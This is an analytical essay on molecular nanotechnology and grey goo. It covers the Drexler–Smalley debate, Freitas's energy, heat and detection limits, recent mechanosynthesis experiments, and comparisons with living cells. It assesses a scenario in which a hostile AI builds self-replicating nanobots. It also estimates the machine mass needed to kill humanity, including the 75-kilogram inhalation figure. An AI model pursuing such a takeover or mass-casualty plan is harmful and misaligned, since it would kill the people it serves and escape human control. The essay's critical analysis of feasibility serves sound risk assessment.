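The formula gives the position of a tool but doesn't predict which chemical reaction will follow when the tool arrives. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought Drexler's plan failed for this reason. His 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* predicts that Drexler's robots will never exist.

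A mailing-list message headed *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* contains long excerpts from Smalley's argument. The bonds around a reacting atom depend on the position and identity of every atom nearby. A machine that inserts one atom must therefore control its neighbours too, and Smalley supposed that it would need a separate arm for each. But the reaction takes place in a space about one nanometre across, and the arms' fingers are also made of atoms, so they can't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom will bond to the finger holding it, so the machine will often be unable to release it in the right place. Smalley considered both problems fundamental.

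However, he had only ever objected to one part of Drexler's idea, which was how the assembler would work in the last nanometre, where the bonds form. A 1997 message, *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*, quotes him as writing that above one nanometre the robot assembler "almost certainly will work".

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters that the two men exchanged. Drexler complained that Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. He wrote that an assembler would hold a reactive molecule, not a loose atom, and bring it against a chosen spot on the workpiece. The other atoms would need no fingers to hold them, because their bonds to their neighbours already keep them in place. In his view, if this gave the wrong product, the designer would change the position, the reactants or the groups around them,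 or make something else.

Freitas and Merkle answer the objections in more detail in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Many reactions involve only two partners, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip carries the other. If that left too little room, ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and the machine would only have to join them. They also point out that the ribosome has neither problem, though it builds proteins with an exact atomic structure by moving one building block at a time into position. Stickiness can even be useful, because a tool needs to grip its load, and it can let go if the load bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool.

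These replies refute Smalley's original claim that the two problems rule out every possible assembler. The ribosome is weaker evidence that an assembler could make diamond, because it works in water and produces flexible chains that fold by themselves. Smalley then accepted that a machine with enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, but argued that it would need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. He overstated the need for water, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes also work in organic solvents. However, those enzymes don't make diamond either.

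Drexler answered that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a vacuum or other controlled surroundings, and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one. He expected the reactions that work reliably this way to make up "a very, very short list".

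By then the two men disagreed about how many reactions a mechanical tool could control, and neither could settle the question with a calculation. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate, although American research money went almost entirely to Smalley's kind of nanotechnology. Drexler did win on the original objections about fingers, but Smalley's last point is still open. It matters more for a replicator than for other machines, because the controllable reactions must be enough to make every part of the replicator, including fresh tool tips. The reactions must also be very reliable. If each step worked 99.9 per cent of the time and nothing corrected the failures, a machine of 70 million atoms would contain about 70,000 faults.

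Computer simulations suggest that particular tool tips should work, but they rely on approximations. Rintamaki gives the example of solving the quantum equations for 300 atoms by brute force, which would require 10⁹⁰⁰ grid points even with only ten per coordinate. He concludes that a simulation can show that a design won't work, but only an experiment can show that it will. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle point out that one workable design would prove feasibility, while a proof of impossibility would have to rule out all designs, and so far nobody has done either.

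### A hundred doublings

Suppose the chemistry does work, and someone builds a replicator that can operate in the open and weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as a bacterium. The carbon in all living things weighs about 10¹⁵ kilograms. To reach that mass, the machines must multiply their total mass by 10³⁰, which takes about 100 doublings, or about 28 hours at 1,000 seconds per doubling. Freitas calculates a shorter time, about two hours, by assuming a smaller starting machine and a total mass that grows 2.7-fold every 100 seconds.

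Calculations like these are the source of the idea that grey goo could consume the world in a day. The arithmetic is correct but misleading, because it assumes the last doubling takes no longer than the first, even though half the final mass is made in that step. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building such machines would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Making 5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms in 1,000 seconds would therefore require 5 × 10¹⁹ watts, almost 300 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

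Replication would take much longer if the machines had to run on sunlight. Freitas supposes that they cover all the land on Earth and capture 30 per cent of strong sunlight for eight hours a day. This would give them an average of 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, enough to build 60,000 tonnes of machinery per second. They could still double about 86 times in the first day, reaching about 60 million tonnes, but they would then be using all the available power and growth would stop being exponential. The remaining 14 doublings would take more than six months.

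Freitas estimated that the plants and other organisms on a square metre of land hold about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a working day. Burning everything alive would release roughly 10²³ joules, about the energy needed to build 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. But carbon that the machines burn turns into carbon dioxide, and they can't also build with it. Freitas therefore doubted that they could turn all the carbon in the biosphere into copies of themselves, though living things would lose the carbon either way.

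Shortages of raw materials could slow the machines further. The diamondoid designs that Freitas examined are between 4 and 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while living things contain only about 0.2 per cent. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying as much as 41 times slower. A designer could avoid some of these shortages by choosing other elements, so this limit is less firm than the one on energy. Distance is an even weaker limit. Machines released from a single site and carried by winds of 10 metres a second would cover the Earth in about a month, or in six hours if released from 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

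### Waste heat and detection

Almost all the energy the machines use ends up as heat. The Earth radiates heat into space, and radiates more as it warms, so Freitas could calculate how fast the machines could work before the surface reached a given temperature. He found that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to finish. He thought this much warming would be barely large enough for climate scientists to notice immediately. Faster machines would be hotter and easier to detect, and above 100 °C they would boil the living things they were consuming.

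The 20-month figure is uncertain because it depends on how much energy replication would take. Freitas's table of results implies that he applied the full 100 megajoules per kilogram to the whole biosphere, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, although less than a quarter of that could become machines. If only the 10¹⁵ kilograms of finished machines are counted, the same 4 °C limit gives about four months. The time is also proportional to the energy needed per kilogram, which could be lower. Photosynthetic organisms use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might reduce the energy needed to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and Freitas calculated that the final doubling could then take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. But Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and he expected machines able to digest every kind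 of living matter to be among the least efficient.

Even four months would give people some warning. Freitas recommended continuous infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface, backed by direct sampling of land, sea and air. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a writer on the mailing list doubted that temperature monitoring alone would catch machines that someone had spread widely before they began to multiply. Peter McCluskey objected that detection may not be the hardest part, citing similar problems, such as AIDS and wildfires, that people can detect long before they can stop them.

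McCluskey also thought Freitas had calculated the wrong limit, because an attacker can destroy a forest without turning it into machines. The attacker needs only enough energy to build enough machines to disable the living matter and then to do the damage. On that basis, McCluskey estimated that destruction could spread about ten times faster. This criticism is sound, and it is much stronger when the target is one species.

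### Machines that live on air

Freitas's paper also covers machines that live on sunlight and air, like Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria. Freitas calls them "aerovores". He thought they would be very difficult to make but possible in theory, since one existing diamondoid design was 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Carbon is the limiting material because air contains so little carbon dioxide. Smaller machines can collect carbon dioxide faster for their weight, but sunlight damages them more easily. Freitas calculated that the smallest practical machine would be about 550 nanometres across, with a 118-nanometre core inside a thick graphite sunshield.

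Freitas calculated that the descendants of a single machine could block out the sun in two days. Their growth would then slow because they would shade one another. The warming limit hardly applies here, since the machines run on sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Satellites and ground instruments could detect a dimming of 1 per cent, but total darkness would follow three and a half hours later. Freitas hoped that sensitive dust monitors would give an earlier warning.

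Two days is a low estimate because it assumes that the machines grow slightly faster than his own formula allows in the strongest sunlight he considered, with no night and no delay in spreading around the world. If they had the weakest sunlight in his range for eight hours a day, they would still darken the sky very quickly, in about a month, with more than two days between 1 per cent dimming and darkness.

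Freitas proposed a defence in which a fleet of nanobots that do not copy themselves would drag a fine net down through the atmosphere and clear it in about 24 hours. A million sites, roughly one per town, would each need to launch 88 kilograms of them. People would have to master nanotechnology and prepare the fleet in advance, so the defence offers no protection if an AI invents the technology first. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Joy objected to this kind of "nanoshield" soon after Freitas proposed it.

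### How little mass an attack on humans would need

Freitas also considered machines that multiply quietly, stop at a planned number and then attack. In one example, they kill a 70-kilogram person within a second by drilling through tissue. This takes about five trillion machines, each two thousandths of a millimetre wide and together weighing about 42 grams. Killing eight billion people this way would take roughly 340,000 tonnes of machines, the cargo of one very large oil tanker. That is about one three-millionth of the mass needed to consume the biosphere, even though drilling is a crude way to kill.

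In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people first inhale the machines. An adult breathes about 10 cubic metres of air a day, so with one machine in every 10 cubic metres, the average person would inhale one daily. By Freitas's figures for the volume of the atmosphere and the weight of an aerovore, that density would require only about 75 kilograms of machines worldwide. Building them would take about as much energy as 230 litres of petrol contain. Even in clean country air, there would be about 200 million ordinary dust particles for every machine.

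The table compares these amounts, using 100 megajoules per kilogram throughout. The last column shows how long humanity would take to use the same energy at its 1998 rate, which Freitas (1999) puts at 1.2 × 10¹³ watts in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*.

| What the machines do | Total mass | Energy to build them | Equivalent human energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the biosphere's carbon into copies | 10¹⁵ kg | 10²³ J | 260 years |
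| Block out the sun | 4 × 10¹¹ kg | 4 × 10¹⁹ J | 5 weeks |
| Kill everyone within a second by drilling | 3 × 10⁸ kg | 3 × 10¹⁶ J | 45 minutes |
| Put one machine a day into everyone's lungs | 75 kg | 8 × 10⁹ J | under a millisecond |

The limits on energy and heat are therefore strong arguments against machines consuming the world in a day, but very weak ones against a deliberate attack on people. The 75 kilograms is a minimum, because rain would wash machines out of the air and the atmosphere takes months to mix, so an attacker would need more of them or many release sites. An inhaled machine would still have to multiply, or make its poison, inside the body. Freitas assumes that the machines can replicate, and his calculations give no reason to believe that a single design could do so both in the open air and in a human lung.

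Freitas also suggested a defence inside the body. About 100 billion medical nanobots, totalling a tenth of a cubic centimetre, could inspect every cell in a person once a day. He expected them to detect a one-milligram infestation within about a thousandth of a second. Like the atmospheric net, this would help only people who already had advanced nanotechnology.

### Factories that cannot run wild

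Drexler argued for factories over free-living replicators in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a 2004 paper with Phoenix that Foresight Institute presents in *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*. They argue that rapid growth requires only a factory that can make another factory, not a microscopic machine that finds its own food. A nanofactory can take in prepared chemicals and electricity and follow outside instructions. It would be unable to move about, live off natural materials or evolve through small mutations.

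The argument concerns engineering as well as safety. A free-living replicator has to carry everything it needs in a body the size of a microbe, including tools to digest many different materials, protection against the weather and a full set of instructions for copying itself. A factory can rely on its surroundings for most of this. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) had already described such a factory, made of many small fabricators, and worked through its power supply, radiation resistance and methods of joining parts. He concluded that the factory should be able to duplicate itself.

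Phoenix and Drexler thought that someone with advanced nanotechnology could build runaway replicators on purpose, but that this would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to do it. They thought governments should prohibit anything resembling these machines. They worried more about other weapons, which would be easier to make and more attractive to armies.

Their argument makes an accident seem much less likely. Whether it does the same for deliberate misuse depends on who the user is. A company or an army has little reason to want a replicator it can't control. A hostile AI might have a good reason, because it would need something to replace its human suppliers. The only obstacle for such an AI would be the difficulty of building one.

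An attacker could also use nanofactories to make large numbers of weapons that don't replicate. On Drexler's figures, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself every hour could become about 17,000 tonnes of factories in a day. But those factories would then give off more than 18 gigawatts of heat, comparable to the output of 18 large power stations, and take in at least 17,000 tonnes of prepared chemicals every hour. That would be much easier to notice than 75 kilograms of dust.

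## What laboratories have managed to build

Smalley expected that machines could control only a very short list of reactions by pushing molecules together. For decades, laboratories demonstrated almost no such reactions. They have now demonstrated a few more, most of them at one Canadian company that began publishing its results in August 2025. No laboratory has yet used such reactions to build a machine, or even a simple three-dimensional object.

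### Moving single atoms

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer reported that they had spelled out the name of their employer, IBM, with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They slid each atom into place with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), a scanning probe microscope that senses a surface through a tiny electric current between the surface and the tip. This proved that people could position single atoms, but it was not mechanosynthesis. According to the wiki diyhpl.us, the experiment took place a few degrees above absolute zero and formed no covalent bonds, the strong bonds of shared electrons that hold diamond together. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, and the atoms would have drifted away on a warmer surface.

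In 2003 N. Oyabu and four co-authors used mechanical force alone to pull a chosen atom out of a silicon surface and then put one back in the same position, forming covalent bonds. They worked at the temperature of liquid helium with an atomic force microscope (AFM), which measures the force between its tip and the surface instead of an electric current. This was mechanosynthesis in the strict sense, although the surface ended up as it had started.

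### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Freitas and Merkle wanted to use such tips to build things out of diamond. They began working on this informally in the autumn of 2000, while both were at the company Zyvex, and the project grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries, according to its *What is a Nanofactory?*. They hoped eventually to build a diamondoid nanofactory, which would require making diamond parts by mechanosynthesis, assembling the parts into machines under computer control, running millions of such assembly lines at once, and having software that could design and test the machines in advance. Most of the effort went into making the parts.

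The basic operation was to carry a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer, to a diamond surface and leave it there. A tool this small can't grip by friction, so it has to bond with the dimer and then break that bond at the right moment. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* compares this to a bricklayer who must glue a hand to each brick, glue the brick to the wall and then rip the hand away.

The post describes one of the collaboration's simulations in detail. The tool was made of joined diamondoid cages in which germanium or silicon atoms replaced two of the corner carbons, in the hope that they would release the dimer more easily. Lowering the tool was easy because the system's energy fell by about 3 electronvolts when the dimer bonded to the diamond as well as to the tool. (Breaking one strong bond takes a few electronvolts.) Raising the tool again was harder, because pulling it off the dimer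 took about 5 electronvolts, more than pulling the dimer back off the diamond. When the atoms' motion was simulated, the germanium tool failed to leave its dimer behind four times in five, and the silicon tool failed every time. The researchers concluded that the germanium tool was good enough for a proof of concept but not for manufacturing.

A later paper reported that in a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool placed the dimer correctly every time. The computational physicist who wrote the post calls this result unlikely, because the atoms would always have to end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but is somewhat unsure how such simulations treat a pulling force. The simulated success rate rose from 20 to 100 per cent when the method changed, so it is not much of a guide to what a real tool would do.

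The first study also found a problem with using many tools at once. Two loaded tools that touched end to end would fuse, and a tool that brushed against the side of another would tear off hydrogen atoms and become useless. Keeping the tools apart would prevent this, but a nanofactory would need millions of them in a small space.

In 2007 Freitas and Merkle completed a three-year computational study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools. Together these could in principle make diamond, graphene (carbon in sheets one atom thick) and all nine tools, and reload the tools after use. A replicator would need a complete set of reactions and tools like this one, which existed only as calculations.

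### Ten months on diamond

The physicist Philip Moriarty led the only experimental group in the collaboration, at the University of Nottingham. He was at first a critic of the subject. In a 2004 debate with an advocate of molecular nanotechnology, he called even the most basic of the proposed reactions "practically near-impossible" and asked how anyone would use one tool to find another. He spent much of his time moving fullerene molecules around on silicon, and had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip, which was Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. But he approved of testing the idea, and the British research council EPSRC funded five years of experiments starting in October 2008. The collaboration put the funding at $3 million.

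The group worked on diamond for ten months and obtained only a few poorly resolved images of its surface. The group never got as far as placing carbon atoms.

Moriarty later explained the difficulty in emails reproduced in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. An AFM gives a sharp picture only if the atoms at the end of its tip are suitably arranged, and tips often lose that arrangement. On silicon, an experimenter can usually restore the tip with a pulse of voltage or by pushing it gently into the surface, which leaves silicon on the end. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to take the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back, and may soon have to repeat the process. A diamond surface also takes much more work to prepare. Silicon only needs to be heated to about 1,200 °C with an electric current, and when it cools it has large terraces that are flat to the atom.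 Other researchers had already imaged diamond with an STM, but Moriarty needed an AFM because he wanted to drive reactions by force. He knew of one paper that was the first to show single atoms on diamond with an AFM.

After about a year the group switched to silicon, which went much better. It used a tip to operate a mechanical switch on the scale of single atoms, which took precise mechanical control but added nothing to the surface. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s, far behind its own timetable.

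### Machines made by ordinary chemistry

Chemists have made moving molecular machines without mechanosynthesis, by mixing ingredients that form trillions of copies at once. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the inventors of molecular lifts, muscles and axles. Other chemists have built "nanocars" with four fullerene wheels on molecular axles. Researchers at first had to push the cars with a microscope tip. They later drove them with electrons or electric fields from the tip, reaching 300 nanometres an hour, or about a millimetre in four and a half months.

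A British team came closer to an assembler by building a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule on one side, swings it across and releases it on the other. Changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid drive each step, so all the arms move together and nobody has to steer them individually.

These machines show that molecules can have working parts and can grip and release a load. But the arm can only move one kind of cargo between two fixed places, and it builds nothing. The chemists also had to design a separate synthesis for each machine, the limitation that Drexler's assembler was meant to remove.

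### Carbon atoms placed on silicon

Some research on diamond mechanosynthesis had already moved into a private company when *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* described the field as "fairly dead" in 2023. According to a biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the chemist Damian Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 alongside Freitas and Merkle, two of the most prominent advocates of diamondoid nanotechnology. The Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints currency and passports, bought the firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle co-authored the new company's main papers.

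The company had far more money than the collaboration. In 2019 the Government of Canada promised C$40 million towards a C$220 million project (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). One of the first intended products was a security feature that counterfeiters couldn't copy. The company's chief counsel told Henderson that people had discussed the idea since the 1950s but "no one has been prepared to throw the money at it" (*Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, 2019).

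Its first results concerned the STM tip, which is ordinarily a piece of sharpened metal. Experimenters often don't know how the tip's last few atoms are arranged, and contact with the surface can rearrange them. If they use such a tip for chemistry, they often don't know the exact structure of one of the reactants. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue and colleagues, 2025) described a replacement, a molecule that stands on a silicon surface and holds up a small reactive group. Every molecule of this kind has the same structure.

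Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, then reversed the microscope's usual arrangement. Their moving probe is a silicon chip with a pyramid on it about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating flattens the top of the pyramid into a clean terrace tens of nanometres across, where they build. On the opposite surface they scatter tall molecules. Each has three legs, a diamondoid cage containing a germanium atom, and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with an iodine atom. These molecules are much sharper than the probe, so each one acts as a tip and produces an image of the flat silicon above it.

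The same molecules serve as tools. A voltage removes the iodine and exposes a highly reactive carbon atom. The researchers line up this carbon with a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper at each attempt. At a certain distance the energy barrier disappears and the hydrogen moves to the carbon. The researchers can then go to an unused molecule, take a new picture of the site and continue working there. This is a good answer to Moriarty's 2004 question of how one tool could find another, since each tool produces an image of its own target.

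Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add carbon. They first removed two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, leaving two reactive spots on the silicon. They then brought a tool close enough for its outer carbon atom to bond to the surface. As they withdrew the tool, the bond between its germanium and carbon atoms broke, leaving the carbon pair attached to both spots. The team arranged nine pairs (18 atoms) in an X. They also made chains of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair to one already in place.

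This closely resembles the Nanofactory Collaboration's simulation of a germanium tool releasing a carbon dimer, except that the surface is silicon. Calculations again predicted the outcome poorly. Cowie and colleagues estimated that the carbon's bond to the surface was almost as strong as its bond to the tool, but slightly weaker. On those figures alone, the carbon should have come away with the tool at least half the time. In the experiments, it nearly always stayed on the surface.

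Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on silicon without the protective layer of hydrogen. The tool left its pair of carbon atoms behind only about half the time, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time. They used it to remove about ten atoms in an L shape, along with a stray atom that one operation had left on the surface.

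| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 4 K | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
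| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

Allis's biography describes these as the first instances of mechanosynthesis that removes or adds atoms. That is too strong, since Oyabu's team had removed and replaced silicon atoms in 2003. The advance is that the researchers know the tool's structure and can change its behaviour by redesigning it. *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay for readers interested in cryonics (the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival), concludes that the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems have turned out to be design problems for these reactions. Its readers have reason to want this to be true, but the conclusion is fair. Smalley's list of controllable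 reactions is still short, however, and none of these additions to it is a reaction on diamond.

The success rates are high for chemistry but low for manufacturing. Making two four-carbon chains side by side takes four transfers, and at the measured rates all four would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. A sequence of 100 steps that each succeed 97 per cent of the time would finish without a fault about once in twenty attempts. Even the perfect record at 77 K is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Checking and correcting after every step would help a great deal, as the removal of the stray atom suggests, but it would slow the work.

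Most of the experiments took place at 4 K (−269 °C). A tool shakes almost nine times as far at room temperature, according to the formula for thermal motion. The result at 77 K (−196 °C) is therefore more encouraging than it looks, because the shaking there is already about half as large as at room temperature. All the experiments took place in an extremely good vacuum, since the exposed carbon atoms would react with air.

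Outsiders can't examine all the evidence. Blue and colleagues treat the underlying data as the company's intellectual property, although academics may ask for it. The company has also applied for patents. *Mechanosynthesis* lists independent replication among the remaining tasks.

### Nothing yet in three dimensions

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes Moriarty, who was asked in 2023 whether Yudkowsky's scenario was plausible. He replied that "We are a long, long, loooong way" from it, and that "Marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon." He pointed out that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure in the 33 years since the IBM experiment. Researchers were still mostly pushing and sliding atoms across surfaces, and routinely picking an atom up and dropping it again was much harder.

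The experiments of 2025 and 2026 have made some progress on that harder problem, at least for carbon pairs on silicon. But Moriarty's main observation still holds. The X is a flat pattern, the four-carbon chains are attached to the silicon at both ends, and the L is a shallow pit. Cowie and colleagues say their results might lead to three-dimensional carbon structures.

Another technique can build upward, but with less control. Researchers use an STM to strip hydrogen from chosen parts of a silicon surface, then let in a gas whose molecules stick only where the hydrogen is missing. Repeating this can build up silicon in layers, and a similar process has put single phosphorus atoms into transistors. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles, so researchers choose the area where they stick but don't fully control how each one bonds.

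Automation has advanced furthest in the older kind of experiment, where molecules slide over a metal. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. One AI model finds molecules on a copper surface, and another has learned by trial and error which current, voltage and speed will move them without damaging the tip. The system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb, and measurements showed that electrons in it behaved as they do in graphene. This took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or 24 per molecule, and a person still had to repair the tip occasionally.

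Each move took about a minute. At one atom a minute, and with no mistakes, assembling the 70 million atoms of Freitas's smallest replicator would take 133 years. Drexler's tiny arm would work 60 million times faster, but somebody would have to build the first one with slow tools like these.

A replicator also needs much more than a way to place atoms. Each CBN tool works once, and the researchers then move on to a fresh molecule that chemists made in a flask. A self-copying machine would have to reload its tools or make new ones. *Mechanosynthesis* argues that the need for cold and vacuum may not matter much, because factories make computer chips under special conditions and the chips then work anywhere. That argument is reasonable for products, but a replicator has to do its manufacturing wherever it is. One in the open air would have to carry its own vacuum chamber and, unless the reactions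 also work when warm, its own refrigerator.

### What failure on a small budget can show

The Nanofactory Collaboration valued the time and equipment its members contributed at about $0.2 million a year until 2007, and about $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. It thought $1 million to $5 million a year would have been ideal. One laboratory ran its diamond experiments for less than a year, and they stopped before anyone could test the proposed reaction, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a germanium tool can place carbon on diamond.

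The diamond experiments are evidence of the limits of planning. Theorists had spent years working out which tool would release a dimer most reliably, but the project stopped because nobody could get a clear picture of the surface. Experimenters who work with diamond might have predicted this problem, but calculations about the reaction itself would not have revealed it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI's designs have to work almost immediately, so a few surprises of this kind could ruin the plan.

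Funders may have had good reasons to stay away, so the lack of money doesn't show that the idea was sound. CBN's project is a fairer test of the idea, because its planned annual budget was roughly 40 times what the collaboration had at its peak, and it was able to switch to an easier material and design a new kind of microscope. It succeeded at a type of reaction that Moriarty had once thought nearly impossible. But the first of these papers came about eight years after the purchase of Nanofactory Corporation, and CBN's largest published carbon pattern contains 18 atoms, about one for every four million in Freitas's smallest replicator.

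## Living cells and designed biology as evidence

An *E. coli* bacterium contains roughly 100 billion atoms, and in rich food it can copy itself in about 20 minutes without a vacuum, refrigerator or microscope. It consists mainly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, the same elements that Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria would take from the air. Microscopic replicators are therefore certainly possible, since they already exist. It is harder to say how much better than a cell a designed machine could be.

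### Bacteria as proof of possibility

Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* opens by describing bacteria as tiny machines that take apart the matter around them, molecule by molecule, and build replicas of themselves. Bacteria "took over the world billions of years before we humans showed up", but the essay still calls grey goo a purely imaginary danger. It argues that artificial assemblers would have the same limits as bacteria, which can't travel far on their own and eventually run out of raw material. The limit on travel is weak, since Freitas calculated that wind could carry such machines around the world in about a month, but the limit on raw material is more serious.

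Bensaude-Vincent (2004) points out in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?* that both sides of the nanotechnology dispute start from the cell. Drexler answered sceptics by arguing that anyone who thought artificial machines could never equal those in cells would have to believe that cells contain some special magic, an idea biologists gave up long ago. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who sponsored Drexler's work at MIT, went further and wrote that "most arguments against nanotechnologies are arguments against life itself". Drexler's opponents Smalley and George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, also described cells as full of nanomachines.

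Drexler and Whitesides disagreed about what engineers should copy from cells. In 1981 Drexler published a table that matched parts of cells with parts of ordinary machines, comparing collagen to a cable, the bacterial flagellum to a drive shaft and the ribosome to a production line. He expected engineers to build the first generation of machines from protein and later ones from something tougher. Whitesides was more impressed by the way cells put their parts together. Molecules jostle at random until their shapes and the weak attractions between them bring them into the right arrangement. Chemists who can use this process, called self-assembly, don't need a mechanical arm to put molecules in place.

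The physicist Richard Jones accepts that cells prove an advanced nanotechnology is possible, but he doubts that they are good evidence for rigid machines. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* quotes his reasons. At the scale of a cell, water behaves like thick molasses, molecules constantly bombard every surface, and nearby objects tend to stick together. Proteins work well under these conditions, but a machine with gears might clog. Jones thinks rigid nanomachines are consistent with the laws of physics, but that nobody knows whether complicated ones could survive in such surroundings. If they worked only in a cold vacuum, he thinks their economic importance would be "virtually nil". That is too pessimistic about factories, which can provide a cold vacuum, but it is a fair objection to machines that must work in the bloodstream.

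### Yudkowsky's argument from weak bonds

Yudkowsky's case that machines could far surpass cells starts with how proteins hold their shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids joined by covalent bonds, which take hundreds of kilojoules per mole to break. The chain folds, and much weaker forces hold most of the folds in place. Hydrogen bonds, which also hold ice together, take a few tens of kilojoules per mole at most to break. Van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between any molecules that touch, take only a few kilojoules per mole. The tendency of oily parts of the chain to avoid water also helps keep the protein folded.

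Yudkowsky makes this argument most fully in a reply in the LessWrong discussion *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. He writes that a material breaks at its weakest joints, so steel beams held together with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. He says flesh is weaker than diamond because proteins fold up "like spaghetti held together by static cling".

Yudkowsky also explains why evolution would have missed stronger designs. Natural selection works through small mutations, each of which generally has to be useful by itself. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so freely rotating wheels are rare in living things, and Yudkowsky knew of only three cases. Stronger bone brings little advantage to an animal whose muscles tear first. He thinks weakly bonded structures are easier to improve by small changes, so evolution tends to keep to them. An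 engineer can avoid all these difficulties by changing several parts at once. He suspects that enzymes could even make diamond if perhaps three things went right at the same time.

For years Yudkowsky expressed this as a contrast between proteins and "covalently bonded" alternatives. Critics with training in physics and chemistry objected that proteins, and the bacteria made from them, are full of covalent bonds. The wording was wrong, and Yudkowsky withdrew one version of the claim. But the error doesn't defeat his argument, because a material with many strong bonds can still break at its weak ones.

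### Strength, toughness and diamond

A more damaging objection is that materials can be strong in different ways. Diamond is extremely hard and withstands enormous steady pressure, but a hammer can shatter it because it lacks toughness, the ability to absorb a blow without cracking. One participant in the LessWrong discussion looked up the figures and found that common diamond scores about 2 on a standard toughness scale, while bone scores 2 to 4, and up to 20 in places where small fractures divert a growing crack. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't expected this. The same participant also found an artificial diamond with a finer internal structure that scores over 26, so a designer could use a material both harder and tougher than bone.

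However, the margin is probably smaller than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. He describes the forces that determine a protein's strength as about a hundred times weaker than the bonds in diamond. That is roughly right for van der Waals forces, but hydrogen bonds are stronger than that. A physicist in the discussion estimated that the best possible composite of diamond and graphene would outperform bone, tooth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten.

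The chemistry blogger bhauth defends evolution's record in *Re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Spider silk can be stronger than steel of the same thickness, and the fibres in wood can be stronger than steel of the same weight. Thin films of artificial diamond, however, broke under less tension than carbon fibre can bear, because real crystals contain flaws where cracks begin. This comparison is weaker evidence about nanobots than it seems because, as one reader replied, someone who could place every atom might avoid the flaws, and the strength of the bonds would then matter again.

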